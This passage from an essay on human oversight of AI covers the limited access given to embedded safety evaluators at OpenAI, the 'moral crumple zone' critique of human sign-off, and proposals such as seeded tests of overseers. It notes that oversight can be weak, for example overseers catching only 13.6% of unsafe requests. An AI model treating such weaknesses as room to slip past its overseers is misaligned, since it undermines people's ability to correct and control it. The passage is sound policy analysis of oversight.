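OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more restrictive. Apollo Research has six people there for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally vouches for the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce, another of the four evaluators, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

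Critics mainly complain that OpenAI controls whom the evaluators meet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company often approves individual members of the evaluators' teams and selects the staff they can speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, though Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

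These limits may already be affecting the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. It quoted Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

Neither company has announced that its evaluators can stop a model, so the evaluators are not overseers in the sense used here. They can give evidence to the person who signs, and can later reveal that the person ignored it. The evidence can prevent harm only if it arrives before the decision, and a four-month study may well finish after the model it examines is no longer in use.

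### The objection that a signature shifts the blame

In 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Part of the reactor core melted, and many people blamed the operators. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses this accident to argue that the person nearest to a complex system often absorbs the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the person who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology.

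Green (2022) makes a similar criticism of the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse by making a flawed system look acceptable and letting the agency and the supplier blame the human when something goes wrong.

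The first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car partly fits this pattern. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and had recently reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, while Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. It would have been fair for the company to share the blame. But Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

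One reply to Elish and Green is that removing the signature may leave nobody responsible. When many people contribute to a release, each can blame the others. Someone who has to sign has a personal reason to ask for the missing log, and can withhold the signature until it arrives. This only works if the person is able to refuse, which brings back the problem McDonald faced.

Another reply is to tie responsibility to power. Britain has done this for senior bank managers since 2016. The regulator can penalise a manager for a bank's violation only if it shows that the manager was in charge of that part of the business and failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. An AI law could use the same test. An engineer who received a misleading summary would then not be liable for believing it, but the executive who allowed two minutes for the review might be.

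The company can also remain liable no matter who signs the confirmation. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its evaluators do not reduce its own accountability. California sued OpenAI itself in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would be able to review that justification. Companies could do the same for confirmation by running seeded tests before they rely on it.

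The objection is strongest against permission prompts, where a user may have seconds to judge a command whose effects the screen does not show. It is much weaker against a senior manager who has the test results, several days to decide and the authority to cancel a launch. Seeded tests would also help to assign blame fairly after an accident. If a company knows that its overseers catch only 13.6% of unsafe requests and keeps relying on them, it has accepted that most of the rest will get through, and it should be held responsible for the resulting harm.
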